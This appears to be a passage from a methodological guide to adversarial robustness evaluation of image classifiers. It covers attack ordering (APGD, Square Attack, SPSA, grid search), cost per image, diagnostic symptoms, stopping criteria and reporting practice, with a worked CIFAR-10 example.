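Random draws work for a similar reason. If 5% of the allowed transformations fool the model, ten draws all fail 60% of the time, but 100 draws all fail only 0.6% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 as the attack in adversarial training, which made training about six times slower.

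The 775-point grid can still miss errors between its points, which are 2 degrees apart in rotation and, on CIFAR-10, 1.5 pixels apart in translation. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search found the most errors. In a subset of its experiments, a grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more than the smaller grid did.

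Engstrom and colleagues also found that training against L-infinity changes doesn't protect a model from rotations and shifts, and that combining the two kinds of attack lowers accuracy further. To combine them, an evaluator could keep the grid over the rotation angle and the two shifts, and run PGD on the pixel values at the grid points with the highest loss.

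## Choosing which optimizers to run and what they cost

Most evaluations need only a well-tuned gradient attack and a gradient-free search on the images where it fails. Other optimizers are worth the extra computation only when the results show a specific problem, such as a loss still rising when the attack stops.

### A working order

1. Measure accuracy on clean images, and leave the ones that the model already mislabels out of the attacks.
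2. Run APGD with cross-entropy, then run it with the targeted DLR loss on the images that remain.
3. Run Square Attack on the survivors.
4. Check the results for the symptoms in the table below. Try the simple fix first, and add another optimizer only if the symptom remains.
5. Report union accuracy over everything that ran.

For limits other than L-infinity, Cinà and colleagues list the minimum-perturbation attacks σ-zero and DDN among the most consistent in AttackBench. σ-zero changes as few pixel values as possible, and DDN minimizes the L2 length of the perturbation.

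Results on one CIFAR-10 network show why the order puts changing the loss before changing the optimizer. The network was trained with 200,000 extra unlabeled images, and two research groups attacked it at 8/255. Uesato and colleagues reported the figures for iterated FGSM, PGD, MultiTargeted and SPSA in 2019, and Croce and Hein reported the others.

| Attack | Cost per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
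| Iterated FGSM, 20 steps | 20 gradient evaluations | 63.65% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 gradient evaluations | 60.17% |
| PGD, margin loss, 200 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 gradient evaluations | 61.10% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 gradient evaluations | 56.27% |
| MultiTargeted, 200 steps, 20 starts per class | 36,000 gradient evaluations | 56.30% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 66.37% |
| SPSA | at least 327,680 queries | 64.9% |

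Targeted APGD matched MultiTargeted with a fortieth of the gradient evaluations. Extra starts didn't make up for an untargeted loss. Uesato and colleagues found that a targeted attack with 200 steps and 20 starts slightly outperformed an untargeted one with 100 steps and 1,000 starts, though the untargeted attack used 25 times as much computation.

A large gap between APGD's results with cross-entropy and with the targeted loss suggests that an evaluation will probably need more attacks, and comparing the two takes little extra compute. Croce and Hein list both results for 28 CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity limits of about 8/255. On 17 of them, the targeted loss lowered accuracy by less than 4 points compared with cross-entropy, and adding the rest of AutoAttack lowered it by at most another 0.27 points. On the other 11, the gap was more than 7 points, and the rest of AutoAttack lowered accuracy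 by more than another point on five of them, including 13.8 points on one.

This warning doesn't work on MNIST. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack left the lowest accuracy on eight of nine MNIST models and tied for lowest on the ninth. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, both versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 90.57%, while Square Attack reduced it to 88.56%. Square Attack is therefore a main attack on MNIST and is worth a larger budget there.

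In *Less is more?*, Melis and Scionis (2025) tested the parts of AutoAttack separately on four robust models and found that simplified sequences often gave comparable results. This is consistent with the 17 models with a small gap, but it is a poor reason to skip Square Attack on a new kind of defense.

### From symptom to choice

| Symptom | Try first | Optimizer to add |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack breaks images that APGD missed | Another loss, or an identity backward pass through a non-differentiable step | Square Attack with more queries and restarts, or SPSA |
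| The loss is still rising at the last step | Twice as many steps | APGD in place of fixed-step PGD |
| The loss cycles through the same values | A shrinking step size | ACG |
| The final loss differs widely between starts | More starts, or starts that vary the model's outputs | ACG |
| Most gradient entries are zero | The DLR loss | Square Attack |
| The output changes from pass to pass | Fixed randomness, then gradients averaged over about 20 passes | Usually none |
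| The perturbation set has no projection formula | An equivalent description of the set that has one | Frank-Wolfe if its linear step is easy, otherwise LPA or PWCF |
| The attacker may make only a few hundred queries | A transfer attack from a similar model | Bayesian optimization on a coarse grid |
| The perturbation has only a few free numbers | More random starts | Grid search or random draws |

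When Square Attack breaks images that APGD missed, its default budget is probably too small to find all the errors. For example, a 2020 CIFAR-10 defense that makes the network discontinuous had 79.28% clean accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 32.34% accuracy under targeted APGD and 20.44% under Square Attack, while FAB broke no images. Raising Square Attack's limit to 10,000 queries and restarting it ten times lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a subset of 500 images.

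Part of the gain from a longer run may come from the schedule for shrinking the squares. AutoAttack uses a schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stops at 5,000, so it never reaches the last two reductions.

The loss can vary between starts on only a few images, and an average over images would hide this. Uesato and colleagues saw such variation in 2019 on some of the images that MultiTargeted broke and PGD didn't. Plotting the final loss of each start separately for each image shows it.

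The last column lists no optimizer for randomized models because query attacks do badly on them. On one randomized CIFAR-10 defense, Square Attack left accuracy at 78.61%, while APGD with averaged gradients left it at 48.81%. FAB is also unsuitable because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a small change in the model undoes them.

For rotations and shifts, an evaluator can use grid search without trying other optimizers first. Testing the 775 combinations described earlier takes less computation than one APGD run on the targeted loss.

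### Cost per image

The figures below are for an image the attack fails to break, since most attacks can stop at the first success. A gradient evaluation takes roughly as much compute as two queries.

| Attack and settings | Gradient evaluations | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 to 1,000 steps, 10 starts | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0 |
| APGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 100 | 0 |
| APGD, targeted DLR, 9 classes, 100 steps each | 900 | 0 |
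| FAB, 9 classes, 100 steps each | at least 900 | 0 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| SPSA, 8,192 vectors, 40 steps | 0 | 655,360 |
| SPSA, 8,192 vectors, 100 steps | 0 | 1,638,400 |
| Second-order attack, 4 steps, 65 Hessian-vector products each | 264 | 0 |
| Bayesian optimization | 0 | 200 to 1,000 |

PGD has no standard settings, so the range here combines the ten starts Carlini and colleagues mention with their estimate that gradient attacks at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps.

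AutoAttack's defaults add up to at least 1,900 gradient evaluations and 5,000 queries, or 6,900 forward passes. Mao et al. and Yang et al. arrived at higher totals. Croce and Hein mention five restarts for each gradient-based attack in their introduction but give different settings later in the paper. An evaluator should count passes with a wrapper around the model instead of copying a total. For randomized models, averaging over 20 passes raises the count to 2,000 gradient evaluations for each APGD loss and 20,000 queries for Square Attack.

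The SPSA query counts depend on what "batch size" means. The 2018 algorithm of Uesato and colleagues makes two queries per random vector, so a batch of 8,192 vectors uses 16,384 queries per step. If the 8,192 in their 2019 check counts queries, 40 steps use 327,680 queries in total. They considered the choice of gradient-free optimizer relatively unimportant, so it makes sense to start with Square Attack, which uses under 2% as many queries.

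The second-order row assumes that the attack estimates each Hessian-vector product by finite differences.

The Bayesian row leaves out the computation needed to fit the statistical model. P-BO uses 50 surrogate gradient evaluations to choose each query, so a run limited to 1,000 queries, ten of them random, uses up to 49,500 evaluations. The method reduces the number of queries to the target but doesn't necessarily reduce computation.

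Gradient attacks that need less computation may replace step 2 of the working order. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that temporarily enlarges the perturbation limit and then restores it. The paper reports higher success rates than AutoAttack on 105 robust models, with 38.3 times less forward and 15.9 times less backward computation. Independent per-image comparisons would strengthen the case for switching.

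### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 images. The survivor counts are invented, and the costs are upper limits.

| Stage | Images attacked | Cost | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 | 1,000 queries | 870 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 870 | 87,000 gradient evaluations | 590 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 590 | 531,000 gradient evaluations | 560 |
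| Square Attack | 560 | 2.8 million queries | 556 |
| SPSA, 40 steps, random sample | 100 | 33 to 66 million queries | 556 |

The targeted loss broke 30 more images, a gap of 3 percentage points, so there is no early warning. Square Attack broke only four of the remaining images.

That result is informative only if Square Attack was working properly. An evaluator can check this by also running it on 100 images that APGD broke, which takes at most 500,000 queries. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's results, Square Attack broke 76% and 79% as many images as targeted APGD did. If it breaks only 20 of the 100 images, its failure on the surviving images is weak evidence that the model is robust.

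Running SPSA on 100 images takes 12 to 23 times as many queries as running Square Attack on all 560, and running SPSA on all 556 remaining images would take 182 to 364 million. But if SPSA could break 15 of the 556, a random sample of 100 would miss all 15 only about 5% of the time, so breaking none of the sample suggests that a full run would lower accuracy by less than about 1.5 points. An evaluator who wants to find errors rather than estimate how many there are should instead choose the remaining images with the smallest margin between the true class and its closest rival.

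Carlini and colleagues also suggest brute-force random sampling as a sanity check, with a few hundred thousand samples for each of about 100 images. This takes about as much computation as SPSA but requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss. If it finds errors that the other attacks missed, those attacks need fixing.

### When to stop

An evaluator can stop when all of the following hold:

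- Doubling the steps of the strongest gradient attack breaks almost no new images.
- The gradient-free attack breaks almost no survivors, and it passed the check on images that APGD broke.
- No symptom from the table remains unexplained.

The threshold for "almost no" depends on the decision and is best set before running the attacks. If a paper claims 60% robust accuracy and the first attack leaves 45%, the claim is already wrong and further attacks only refine the figure. Ranking two models that differ by one point takes much more work, because one more attack could lower either score by a point. A tight certificate can also end the search.

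If the gradient-free attack breaks many survivors, the evaluator should repair the gradient attack before reporting a union accuracy.

### What to report

- The perturbation set, including ε and the valid pixel range, and clean accuracy on the same images.
- For each attack, the library and version, loss, steps, step size, starts and random seeds, and how the evaluator chose them.
- The number of forward and backward passes per image, and whether the attack stopped at its first success.
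- Accuracy after each stage, then union accuracy.
- A file that lists which attacks broke each image, along with the altered images.
- For randomized models, the number of passes averaged and the spread over repeated evaluations.

Cinà and colleagues found that different libraries' versions of the same attack can give very different results, so the choice of library matters. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. They also ask researchers to release their code and trained weights. In one re-evaluation of 2018 defenses, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

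The report should also include warnings from the software. A copy of AutoAttack's code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face checks for random outputs, an unexpected output range, models that change during use, and too few classes for the targeted attacks.

### Claims the result can't support

The 55.6% union accuracy applies to one perturbation set and one group of attacks, so it doesn't establish robustness to rotations, other norms or a larger ε. Square Attack broke four more images, but this doesn't show that it is a better optimizer than APGD, since more APGD restarts might have broken the same four.

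A defense that combines gradient masking with randomness can withstand all four parts of AutoAttack, because masking weakens gradient attacks and randomness weakens query attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomized ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for it. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could pass every item on their checklist. For a defense that does more than adversarial training, the evaluator therefore has to study how it works and design an attack against that mechanism.
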